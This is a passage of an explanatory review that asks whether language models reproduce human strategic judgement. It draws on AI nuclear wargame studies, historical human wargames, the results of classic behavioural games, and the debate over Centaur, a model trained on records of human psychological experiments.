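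League and Dawson found more direct evidence that a game's aims affect whether models escalate. Their models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had some new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

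League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't give the exact number. Suppose they ran each version three times, and the models used nuclear weapons in all three runs of the last version but in none of the others. If Red's orders made no difference, the chance that all three nuclear runs would fall in the last version would be 1 in $\binom{9}{3}=84$. With two runs of each version it would be 1 in 15, and with one run of each, 1 in 3. So the result may be quite strong evidence that Red's orders mattered, or hardly any evidence, depending on the number of runs.

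*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, a much larger study of a dispute without nuclear war, also found that the wording of a briefing affects how much models escalate. It used eight models in 3,604 games about American pressure on Greenland. All eight escalated more when the briefing was framed around possible American coercion. In the English-language games, a briefing that emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual level.

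The models' aims and rules can't fully explain the escalation, because models given the same aims and rules behaved so differently in Payne's alliance scenario. The shared aims and rules may still explain why even the more restrained models eventually used nuclear weapons, and why no model ever made a concession.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

League and Dawson's games had neither the fixed aims nor the menu that Payne's had. To find out which difference matters, they propose running one fixed version of a model through a single scenario a few hundred times. Some runs would have a menu and others would allow free text. Within each group, players would have fixed aims in half the runs and choose their own in the rest.

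With 100 runs of each of the four combinations, researchers could compare 200 runs with set goals against 200 without. A difference in nuclear use of more than about 10 percentage points would be statistically significant. If escalation depended mostly on the goals or the menu of actions, the earlier studies' results would be due more to the design of their games than to the models.

This experiment would not separate the effects of the written record from those of preference training, because a single model has only one training history. To separate them, researchers could run the same four combinations on versions of one model saved at different stages of training. The developers of Olmo 3 have released such versions. If preference training produces restraint, nuclear use should drop after that stage, and a deadline should partly reverse the drop. To test the effect of the written record,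 researchers could train an extra copy of the model on accounts of negotiated settlements and wars that ended early. Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more about these subjects, partly because future models will learn from what they write.

### What people do

People might also have used nuclear weapons in Payne's game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) compares rival simulations of the Cold War built in the mid-1950s by two groups at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that shaped early nuclear strategy. One group, made up of mathematicians, reduced the world to quantities. Their players managed 19 countries with simple economies, and a table set fixed losses for a hydrogen bomb attack, such as 50% of capital and 30% of population.

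Players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both countries.

RAND's social scientists found this design ridiculous and created a more realistic game, in which players had to use their knowledge of each country's politics and history. The players never used nuclear weapons. One of the researchers recalled that they felt a "sense of crushing responsibility". Some players who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

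Emery argues that realism engaged the players' emotions, while abstraction let them treat deaths as numbers. The comparison involves only a few games with different players and designers, and Emery admits that it isn't certain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily. Rivera and colleagues cite Emery for the finding that computer models escalated more than people, but people made the moves in both of these games. The comparison is still directly relevant to language models because Payne's tournament, with its territorial score and fixed rates of loss, looks much more like the mathematicians' version.

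Payne also suggests that models escalate because they lack the fear that affected Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), models' ability to act quickly and without emotion may be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders often need to understand the non-material harm of war and let tempers cool. Drawing on the RAND games, researchers could test Payne's suggestion by giving people and models two versions of a scenario, one that reports casualties as percentages and one that describes them. If only the people were more cautious in the second version, that would support it.

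Senior officials generally refrained from using nuclear weapons in more realistic games. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of American wargames. Players decided against nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports how often each reason came up in the 26 games, which took place between 1958 and 1972. Players mentioned deterrence in 12 games, practicality in nine and reputation in eight. They mentioned ethical reasons in only three, and the precedent that nuclear use would set in one.

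These counts weaken one of Payne's arguments. Payne takes the models' lack of horror and their practical talk about nuclear weapons as signs that they don't share the human taboo against using them. But officials who refused to use nuclear weapons talked in much the same way, and Emery found no explicit moral arguments in the available records of either RAND game. Models may have learned how strategists talk but not what restrained them, which would be hard to learn from text if the strategists seldom put it into words.

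Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable and complains that even the study's appendix describes most scenarios in only a few words. If a "Poland crisis" never involved American troops, it would be no surprise that nobody used a nuclear weapon. At least one game was a harder test, because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe as possible, and the players still couldn't see how bombing would deter further attacks.

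Pauly also found that these officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. A student control group might therefore make Payne's models look more human than a group of officials would. The choice of control group matters more for nuclear weapons than for most subjects, because nuclear weapons are one of the exceptions to Kertzer's finding that elites and the public usually respond alike.

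Even experienced players sometimes escalate. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and shocked its participants. In the crisis simulations behind *The Coming Storm*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, most participants felt drawn to escalate as a regional war came closer, although they expected to gain little from it.

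Models can also be more cautious than humans. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI-led and a human-led American team in the same simulated Taiwan crisis. The AI-led team seemed to want to minimise confrontation, which made the human players representing China more willing to act against it. The human-led team chose not to use force to defend two groups of outlying islands, but it escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. This was a single exercise, but something similar happened to GPT-5.2 in the open-ended games, where opponents learned that they could safely put pressure on it.

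Real leaders have been more restrained than most of these players. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, points out that leaders often hold back when the stakes are highest. During the Cuban missile crisis, US policymakers did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane.

Payne warns that the historical record may be misleading, because we may never have seen a crisis severe enough to break the nuclear taboo. Suppose there have been 20 crises in which nuclear use was a serious possibility. Even if none of them led to nuclear use, the true risk in each could have been as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is still far below the rate in Payne's games, but few real leaders have been told in a briefing that only a nuclear attack can save their country.

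### Evidence about models or about people

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models produce evidence only about models, and that treating these games as wargames is a "category error". They would rather use models to write scenarios, help players think through an adversary's likely responses and analyse the notes afterwards, and they say that none of these jobs requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement. Thinking through an adversary's responses surely does require some simulation of that judgement. But a player who can reject a bad suggestion takes less of a risk than an analyst who treats a model's moves as evidence about people.

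Payne agrees that researchers must first establish how models do and don't imitate human reasoning. With the models calibrated, Payne argues, researchers could run thousands of games to test alliances or methods of deterrence, which would be far too expensive with people. Payne already sees some human patterns in the tournament: Claude managed escalation like a skilled leader, GPT-5.2's forecasts showed wishful thinking, and Gemini's play recalled Richard Nixon's "madman theory", the idea that a leader gains by seeming irrational.

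Resemblances like these are too easy to find, because history contains patient, naive and erratic leaders, and almost any behaviour will remind us of somebody. Calibration would mean predicting how a particular group of people will act in a particular situation, then checking the prediction against what they do.

League and Dawson agree that games between models are mostly evidence about models, but think this is a good reason to run them. They expect governments to make more decisions with AI advice, so anyone trying to predict those decisions will need to know what the models tend to advise. To measure these tendencies, they would compare models' choices with human play, historical cases and the best strategies that can be calculated using game theory.

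Payne's tournament did not include a comparison with officials playing the same scenarios under the same scoring rules, with and without deadlines. If officials also made none of the eight concessions, the rules would be the likely reason. If they did make concessions, the models' failure to do so would look like a real difference from people.

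## Do models play simple strategic games as people do?

Wargames are open to dispute because nobody knows the best move, few expert teams play the same scenario, and a new briefing can change the result. Economists avoid these problems by studying strategic judgement in games with a few fixed rules. Many people have already played the best-known ones, so researchers have human choices to compare with a model's. They can also use the rules to calculate the equilibrium, a benchmark that doesn't depend on what people do. These games are much less realistic than wargames, so a match is only weak evidence that a model would match people in a crisis, though a clear mismatch in such a simple setting is more worrying.

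### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) describes a game designed to show how many steps ahead people think. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without knowing the other's request. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

Asking for 20 is the safe choice. But if the other player asks for 20, asking for 19 earns 39 shekels. If the other player anticipates this and asks for 19, asking for 18 earns 38, and so on down to 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best reply to it is 20 again. This means no pair of fixed requests is a Nash equilibrium, and the players have to randomise.

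To find the probabilities, write $p(x)$ for the chance that the opponent asks for $x$. A request for 20 always earns 20, and a lower request $x$ earns $x+20\,p(x+1)$ on average. A player will mix several requests only if they all earn the same, so

$$x+20\,p(x+1)=20,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p(x+1)=\frac{20-x}{20}$$

Setting $x$ to 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15 gives probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% for requests of 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16, which add up to 75%. The formula would assign 30% to a request for 15, but only 25% is left, so 15 gets that 25% and lower requests get zero probability. A player who asked for 14 would earn $14+20\times0.25=19$ on average, which is less than 20, so nobody gains by going lower.

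The table compares this equilibrium with the requests of the 108 people in the original experiment. The last column shows what each request would earn on average against an opponent drawn at random from those people.

| Request | Steps below 20 | People | Equilibrium | Average earnings against these people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% | 20.4 |
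| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 13% | 0% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

The level-k model of strategic thinking classifies players by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player asks for 20, the obvious number, without considering the opponent. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent and asks for 19, a level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent and asks for 18, and so on. Arad and Rubinstein concluded that almost everyone used at most three steps. A player's request is an imperfect sign of their reasoning, though, because people who asked for 16 or less often said they had guessed.

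People's average request was 17.1, close to the equilibrium average of 16.75. But only 7% of people asked for 15 or 16, compared with half of players in equilibrium, a difference that a study comparing only averages would have missed.

Taking three steps earned the most, while taking five would have earned less than taking none. Doing well means stopping one step beyond the opponent, which requires knowing how many steps people usually take.

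### Eight models from early 2024

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) gave the game to eight models, in 1,000 separate sessions each. Most models asked for 19 or 20, so they appeared to reason less deeply than people. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time. GPT-3.5 was the main exception; its requests averaged 15.5 and were more widely spread than people's. No model's distribution of requests matched the human one, and the larger models were not consistently closer to it.

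GPT-4's choices differed from those of nearly nine in ten people, but it still played reasonably well. Always asking for 19 would have earned 20.2 shekels a game against the original players, who averaged 20.3 against each other.

Some of the models' explanations contained mistakes. To justify requesting 20, Claude 3 Opus wrote that it would earn the bonus if the other player asked for 19, which reverses the rule. It also called two requests for 20 a fair outcome. A low level may therefore reflect a misreading or a concern for fairness, rather than a failure to think about the other player.

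The answers also depended on details that shouldn't matter. The table shows average requests when Gao and colleagues changed the language of the instructions or told the model what kind of player it was.

| Instructions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English, no role | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Chinese | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Spanish | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| German | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| English, "rational player" | 15.3 | 19.0 |
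| English, "human player" | 15.3 | 19.0 |

For GPT-3.5, translating the rules from English into German moved the average by more than two steps. Telling it to play as a human made its answers less varied and less like people's. Gao and colleagues also recruited 143 Americans and gave the models a persona based on each one, but the answers became neither more varied nor more human. Claude 3 Sonnet's answer changed over time, from nearly always 20 in April 2024 to nearly always 19 in October.

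The Americans reasoned less deeply than the original players, so the human distribution depends on who took part. The gap between the shallow models and people would have looked smaller if researchers had started with the American sample.

Changing the rules provides a stricter test. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. The equilibrium stays the same, because equilibrium players never ask for 11 (*General Social Agents*, 2025). People still asked for 19 more often than before. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers, while GPT-3.5 shifted towards 12. Of the versions tested on the original game, only a GPT-4o trained on the human answers was statistically indistinguishable from people.

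### Games a model has already read about

Models had looked much better in an older experiment, the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is zero, because players have a reason to go lower whenever the average is above zero. People's first guesses average about 37. Earlier studies had found that language models reasoned at least as deeply as people in this game.

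Gao and colleagues suspected that the models had memorized the experiment. They asked each model 100 times to state the instructions for both games. The models gave correct instructions for the beauty contest 75% to 100% of the time, but even the best model gave correct instructions for the 11–20 game only 2.9% of the time.

This shows that the models had learned far more about one game than the other, but it doesn't prove that their human-like guesses came from memory. A person who has read about the beauty contest can still reason through it. A model's failure to recite the rules of the 11–20 game is also weak evidence that the game was absent from its training data, which may describe it under another name. The game has since become a common test for language models, so newer ones have probably been trained on text about it, including Gao and colleagues' results.

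A better test, like the one with atomic chess, changes a familiar game so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes two such experiments from the same year. Nie and colleagues found that models performed much worse when randomly generated payoffs replaced the named games. Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs, but models kept playing the familiar strategy. Both results suggest that earlier studies overestimated how well models reason about unfamiliar opponents.

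### Ten steps, if someone supplies the number

Zhang and Sarkar also reworked the 11–20 game so that players ask for 50 to 70, and the main bonus goes to whoever undercuts the other by exactly two. The level-0 request is 70, level 1 is 68, and level 10 is 50. They added a five-player game in which the correct sequence runs 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, so that a model can't succeed just by subtracting a constant at each step.

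When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the exact best reply in about 88% to 91% of trials of the reworked game, at depths of up to ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 49% of trials, but was within one step in 99%. Its individual steps were correct, but it usually took one too few. Experiments on people have found depths of about four steps at most, so these models can reason through more steps than people normally do.

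A model that can reason through ten steps may still misjudge how many to take against a given opponent. In a second condition, the models saw 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the opponent's level of reasoning. With fairly consistent opponents, they still chose the exact best reply in 81% to 91% of trials of the reworked 11–20 game. They did so in only 10% to 18% of trials of an auction where losing bidders also pay, and in under 3% of trials of a bargaining game. Against an opponent who did not reason at all, the models tended to reason several steps too far.

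The models overestimated how cunning their opponents were. The study had no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would have judged the opponents more accurately.

Models also reasoned more deeply than people in guessing games. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2024 study by Kader and Lee in which reasoning models reached nearly three steps of reasoning and people fewer than two. In a beauty contest study by Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), models guessed about 18. Against people who averaged 37, the winning number would have been about 25. The models' guess was closer to that than the typical human guess was, but it would have been right only if people reasoned more than they do.

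### Rock-paper-scissors over 300 rounds

In a long game, a player can learn about a particular opponent. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people who had played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 computer programs, or bots. The equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, which protects a player from being exploited but also prevents them from exploiting an opponent.

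All the bots played in ways that an observant player could exploit. Some followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others tracked the opponent's patterns and played to beat the next move they predicted.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates against the bots with fixed rules. The smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its results declined as the game went on. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people won less often than they would have by playing randomly, while the three stronger models did slightly better than random.

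To explain the difference, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves computer programs. It searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move. Among the simple programs, the one that best described people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the program for GPT-5.1 was more detailed still.

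Wang and colleagues call this deeper strategic behaviour. The models' advantage was a more detailed record of the opponent's behaviour, not more steps of "they think that I think". All the programs, including the one for people, treated the opponent as someone with habits who was not studying the player in return, so everyone was at level 1 in level-k terms. Part of the models' advantage may be memory, since people had to remember each round's result after seeing it.

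The programs are hypotheses that fit the data, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that they describe what happens inside a person or a model. But they do allow a direct test of how closely the models' play matches people's. The program fitted to people predicted the models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people's moves less well than the program fitted to people. An analyst who practised against GPT-5.1 would be preparing for an opponent that is quicker than most people and organised differently.

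This ability is recent. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance over ten rounds and GPT-4 was still worse than people.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with people. The models did better than people against a bot that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones. Against a bot that changed winning moves and repeated losing ones, people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost on average, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. The first bot's strategy is a well-known human habit. Models that had learned about this habit from text may have been slow to notice an opponent who reversed it, though the study didn't test this explanation.

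### A tournament that people won

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports on tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a classic game about dividing forces between battlefields, in which people came out ahead of language models. Here, two presidential candidates each divide 100 campaign trips between nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. An even split of about 11 trips per state loses to a plan that gives up one state and sends an extra trip to each of the others, but that plan can also be beaten.

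In the largest tournament, 207 human plans and 207 plans from 26 models all played each other. Human plans took every place in the top ten, as they had when only a few models took part. On average, human plans won 4.63 states per match and model plans won 4.37.

Scores varied widely between models. Each match distributes one point, so the published model scores imply that the average human plan earned about 238 points from its 413 matches, and the average model plan about 175. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268, all well above the average person. The pool also contained many small or old models, including a version of Llama 3.1 that averaged 67.

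The human players were volunteers, many trained in mathematics, computing or economics, and the best of them earned 357 points. The result is therefore better evidence that the best people beat the models than that people in general do. Comparing top tens also favours a more varied group, because unusual plans are more likely to finish very high or very low.

The models' plans were certainly less varied. About 43% of the numbers in them ended in 1, compared with 19% in people's plans, probably because 100 trips split evenly among nine states is about 11 each. Dagaev and colleagues sorted the plans by how many states received more than 11 trips. Nearly half of the human plans had five such states, enough for a majority, compared with only 19% of the model plans. By elimination, about 27% of model plans had no state above 11, compared with about 2% of human plans. Such a plan is close to an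 even split or leaves trips unused.

The study translates these counts into levels of reasoning, but the labels are doubtful. It assigns level 0 to plans with exactly one state above 11 trips, which can describe both an almost even split and a plan that sends all 100 trips to a single state. The scores and the number patterns are more informative than the levels.

People hardly changed their plans when models joined the tournament. In a 2025 beauty contest game by Barak and Costa-Gomes, however, people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. Replacing one human player in a wargame with a model could therefore change how the remaining people play, even if the model imitated that player perfectly.

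### Fixed levels and remembered solutions

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) proposes that a model's choices are so uniform because the model recognises the type of game, retrieves a level of reasoning associated with it, and stays at that level. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models, which date from 2024 and have up to 32 billion parameters, in the beauty contest and a public goods game.

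In the beauty contest, each model mostly guessed one or two numbers, while people's guesses fell into several groups. The largest model guessed 44.44 almost every time. That number is $100\times(2/3)^2$, which is two steps down from 100 but less than one step down from 50, the usual starting point in level-k studies. The model's level is therefore uncertain unless we know where its reasoning began.

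The public goods game tests whether players adjust their contributions over repeated rounds. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and may put some into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. People start by giving around half, then cut their contributions by about 0.9 tokens a round. Models of every size raised their contributions slightly on average. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the largest model kept contributing as before in all but one of the settings tested.

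When Teo asked a simpler question, the largest model responded to other players much as people do. Told their average contribution, it raised its own by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token in that average, which is close to the human range. But repeating this reaction over ten rounds didn't reproduce the decline in people's contributions.

Newer models are less static than this. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half its choices through round nine and never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. It adapted more sharply than people, who usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in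 the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 adapted less than people, cooperating 57% of the time in that round.

In an earlier paper, the survey of 15 comparisons between people and models, Teo offers a more general theory. It treats a human choice as a calculated solution plus a correction, $\delta$, that arises because people have limited time and attention:

$$y_{\text{human}}=y_{\text{strategic}}+\delta,\qquad y_{\text{model}}=y_{\text{strategic}}$$

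People have to work out how to play a game, and the shortcuts they take produce $\delta$. A model trained on the solution to a famous game can retrieve it without these shortcuts, so Teo expects the model's $\delta$ to be close to zero. In an unfamiliar game, the model should make errors, but in a different pattern from people's. If Teo is right, better prompts won't make a model play like a person, and models can replace people only where $\delta$ is small.

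The retrieval theory explains why stronger models move towards the equilibrium in the beauty contest. It also fits the finding that some models keep playing the familiar strategy after the payoffs change. But it has trouble explaining play in the prisoner's dilemma. Textbooks give defection as the solution in the final round, yet Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated there more than people do. If the model retrieved a rule about fairness instead, the theory no longer predicts which remembered answer a model will give. Retrieval also does not explain the rock-paper-scissors results, because the stronger models had to learn each bot's habits during play.

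### Averages that match people's

Models match people in several broad results. Teo's survey reports that Mei and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with data from 88,595 people in bargaining, trust and cooperation games, and found its average behaviour statistically indistinguishable from that of a random human. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people and the stronger models both won less often as the bots became more complex. Zheng and colleagues found that models, like people, cooperated more when another round was likely, though the models responded less to changes in the game. People's cooperation rose from 9% when there was no chance of another round to 38% when the chance was 75%. As with students standing in for officials, such matches are better evidence of which way a change will push people than of how many will make each choice.

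An average over many models can be misleading. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The human average in one-round versions is about 37%, near the middle of that range. A mixed group of models might therefore cooperate about as often as people do, even though hardly any of the models resembled a typical person. New versions could also change the group's average. Cooperation in Google's Flash models rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 57% in Gemini 3, while in OpenAI's small models it fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to under 2% in GPT-5 Nano.

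Older models often took fewer steps of reasoning than people, while some newer ones take more or track their opponents better. Models' lack of variety has been more persistent. On Teo's measure, the spread of human guesses in the beauty contest was 0.200, while a single model configuration reached 0.109. Raising the temperature widened the cluster of guesses around one number but didn't create the separate groups seen among people. Preference training may narrow a model's answers, but it can't fully explain the lack of variety, because the pretrained versions' first contributions in the public goods game varied no more than those of the versions trained as assistants.

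Pooling different configurations raised the spread to 0.179, which is close to the human spread. But a pool can have the right spread and still have the wrong share of players at each level.

The best request depends on those shares. Suppose an analyst had used GPT-4 in early 2024 to predict how people would play the 11–20 game. The simulated opponents would all have asked for 19, so the analyst would have asked for 18 and expected to earn 38 shekels. Against the original human players, asking for 18 would have earned 20.4 shekels on average, while asking for 17 would have earned 23.

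## Does training on records of human decisions close the gap?

One way to make models choose more like people is to give them records of what people chose. Some researchers train a model on the results of many experiments. Others give it one person's interview or survey answers and ask it to respond as that person would. Game researchers have combined a model of human moves with a program that plans ahead. These methods have improved predictions of human behaviour, but the records come from laboratories, surveys and games rather than crises.

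### Centaur

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text. The experiments contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, in tasks such as remembering lists or picking between slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers trained the model to predict the next token, but counted the loss only where the text recorded a participant's response. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total.

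The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with Llama and with specialised models that psychologists had designed for each task. Centaur's average loss on these participants was 0.44, which means it typically assigned a probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64%, to the choice a person made. The table converts the other published losses in the same way.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 | Specialised model |
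|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The last three rows are more interesting because Centaur had not seen those experiments. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The third test added a third option to a task that Centaur had been trained on with two. The fourth used questions based on an American law school admission test, and the researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur gained in every case, though its lead over the specialised models is partly due to how they were compared. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, but here one set of parameters was used for everybody.

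In one test of strategic judgement, Centaur predicted the choices of either people or an artificial player in four economic games. It was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the artificial player. People in the original study were also worse at predicting the artificial player, so the researchers count this as a success. It is a success at reproducing human judgement, but the same weakness would be a drawback in an adviser whose opponent was taking advice from a machine.

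The improvement on unfamiliar tasks has held up in a larger collection of experiments. In the 2026 study that found post-trained models less human-like, Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks outside its training set. It predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations on average, about twice the loss they measured from ordinary instruction or reasoning training. Post-training therefore makes models less like people because of its aim, which developers could change.

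### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

Centaur is scored on how well it predicts a person's next choice from their earlier ones. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this is much easier than behaving like a person throughout a task.

Suppose someone plays the left of two slot machines 50 times, notices that the right one now pays more, and plays that one 50 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same rule is used to generate the choices, starting with the left machine, it never switches to the right one.

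Namazova and colleagues found something similar in Centaur. In a task where the payouts reversed halfway through, it predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it made choices on its own, some of its simulated players never switched. This part of the evidence is weaker because the choices it predicted came from a simple learning formula rather than from people. The other two tasks used human data. In one, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur's simulated players did not. In the other, a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model did, and it made far more errors than people when it chose on its own.

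Binz and colleagues, who developed Centaur, had reached a more favourable conclusion about the task with turns left. They reported that Centaur, playing alone, scored 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as people did. The scores are compatible with the less favourable finding, because a model can match people's total without exploring when they do. The two accounts of exploration are harder to reconcile, and an independent team would need to run both analyses on the same simulated games to resolve the disagreement.

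The difference between the two kinds of test matters for crisis planning. An analyst predicting an adversary's next move has a record of the adversary's earlier moves, so a model like Centaur might help. In a simulation of a whole crisis, the model has only its own earlier moves to work from, and small errors can build up from one round to the next.

### Does Centaur read the instructions?

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that followed this order would no longer have matched the participants' choices. Centaur mostly kept matching them, and it still predicted them better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. In two tasks, it did so even when Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past choices.

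Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in people's answers, such as repetition or alternation, but the model did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions. An outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought the critique shifted the burden of proof but didn't refute the wider research programme.

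Oh and Gobet ran a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026). They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then used eight of them to measure how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived as they removed information step by step from 27 experiments. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of that advantage. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing. So on average a list of past choices was not enough to beat guessing, and these models used the content of the experiments.

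That answers the charge that these models only copy patterns, but it is less reassuring about whether they follow instructions. In a laboratory task with many trials, a model can usually work out the rules from the trials, so it loses little by ignoring the opening instructions. The carrier game had only two rounds, and the president's order of priorities appeared only in the briefing, so a model that had learned to skim instructions would miss the most important information.

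Oh and Gobet also found that each doubling of data of the same kind helped less than the one before. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new people doing familiar experiments. All 14 of their trained models beat the best untrained model in the study, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 unfamiliar ones, where larger models still had a clear advantage. Adding new kinds of experiment might help more than adding participants, but the study could not test this because every sample included all 160 experiments.

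Crises would take a model well beyond the conditions in Psych-101. Bowers (2025), a psychologist and critic of Centaur, tested the model outside those conditions by giving it longer and longer lists of digits to remember. It sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, whereas most people manage about seven. Centaur had matched people on the lists in its training data without learning the limits of human memory. A simulated official based on such a model might remember every cable after three nights without sleep, when a real official would probably forget some.

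Two other critiques concern how the choices are produced. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour indicates a shared mechanism. Oh and Gobet accept the point about mechanism and recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given task. For predicting choices, the lack of a mechanism matters most in unfamiliar scenarios, where a mechanism shared with humans would be the best reason to expect the model to keep matching their choices.

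### Why matching the training data proves little

Centaur's training did not prepare it for the 11–20 game, in which players try to ask for exactly one shekel less than their opponent. Gao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distribution of its requests with that of the original 108 players. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap.

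| Model | Divergence from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 |
| Centaur | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 trained on the game | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o trained on the game | 0.015 |

Centaur was about twice as close to people as Llama 3, a near relative of the model it was built from, but the remaining difference was still far too large to be due to chance. Its answers varied, but not in the way people's did. It asked for 20, 19, 18 and 11 more than 10% of the time each, but asked for 17, the most common human request, no more than 10% of the time. Some of its explanations also got the rules wrong, such as asking for 19 because the other player would probably ask for 18.

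The trained GPT-4o's close match is less impressive than it looks, because Gao and colleagues trained it on 108 human choices, with reasons reconstructed from the published descriptions, and then compared its answers with those same choices. Drawing at random from the 108 recorded requests would also have matched people. But those draws would still produce 17 nearly a third of the time even if players could ask for only 1 to 7 shekels, or if the bonus went to whoever asked for more.

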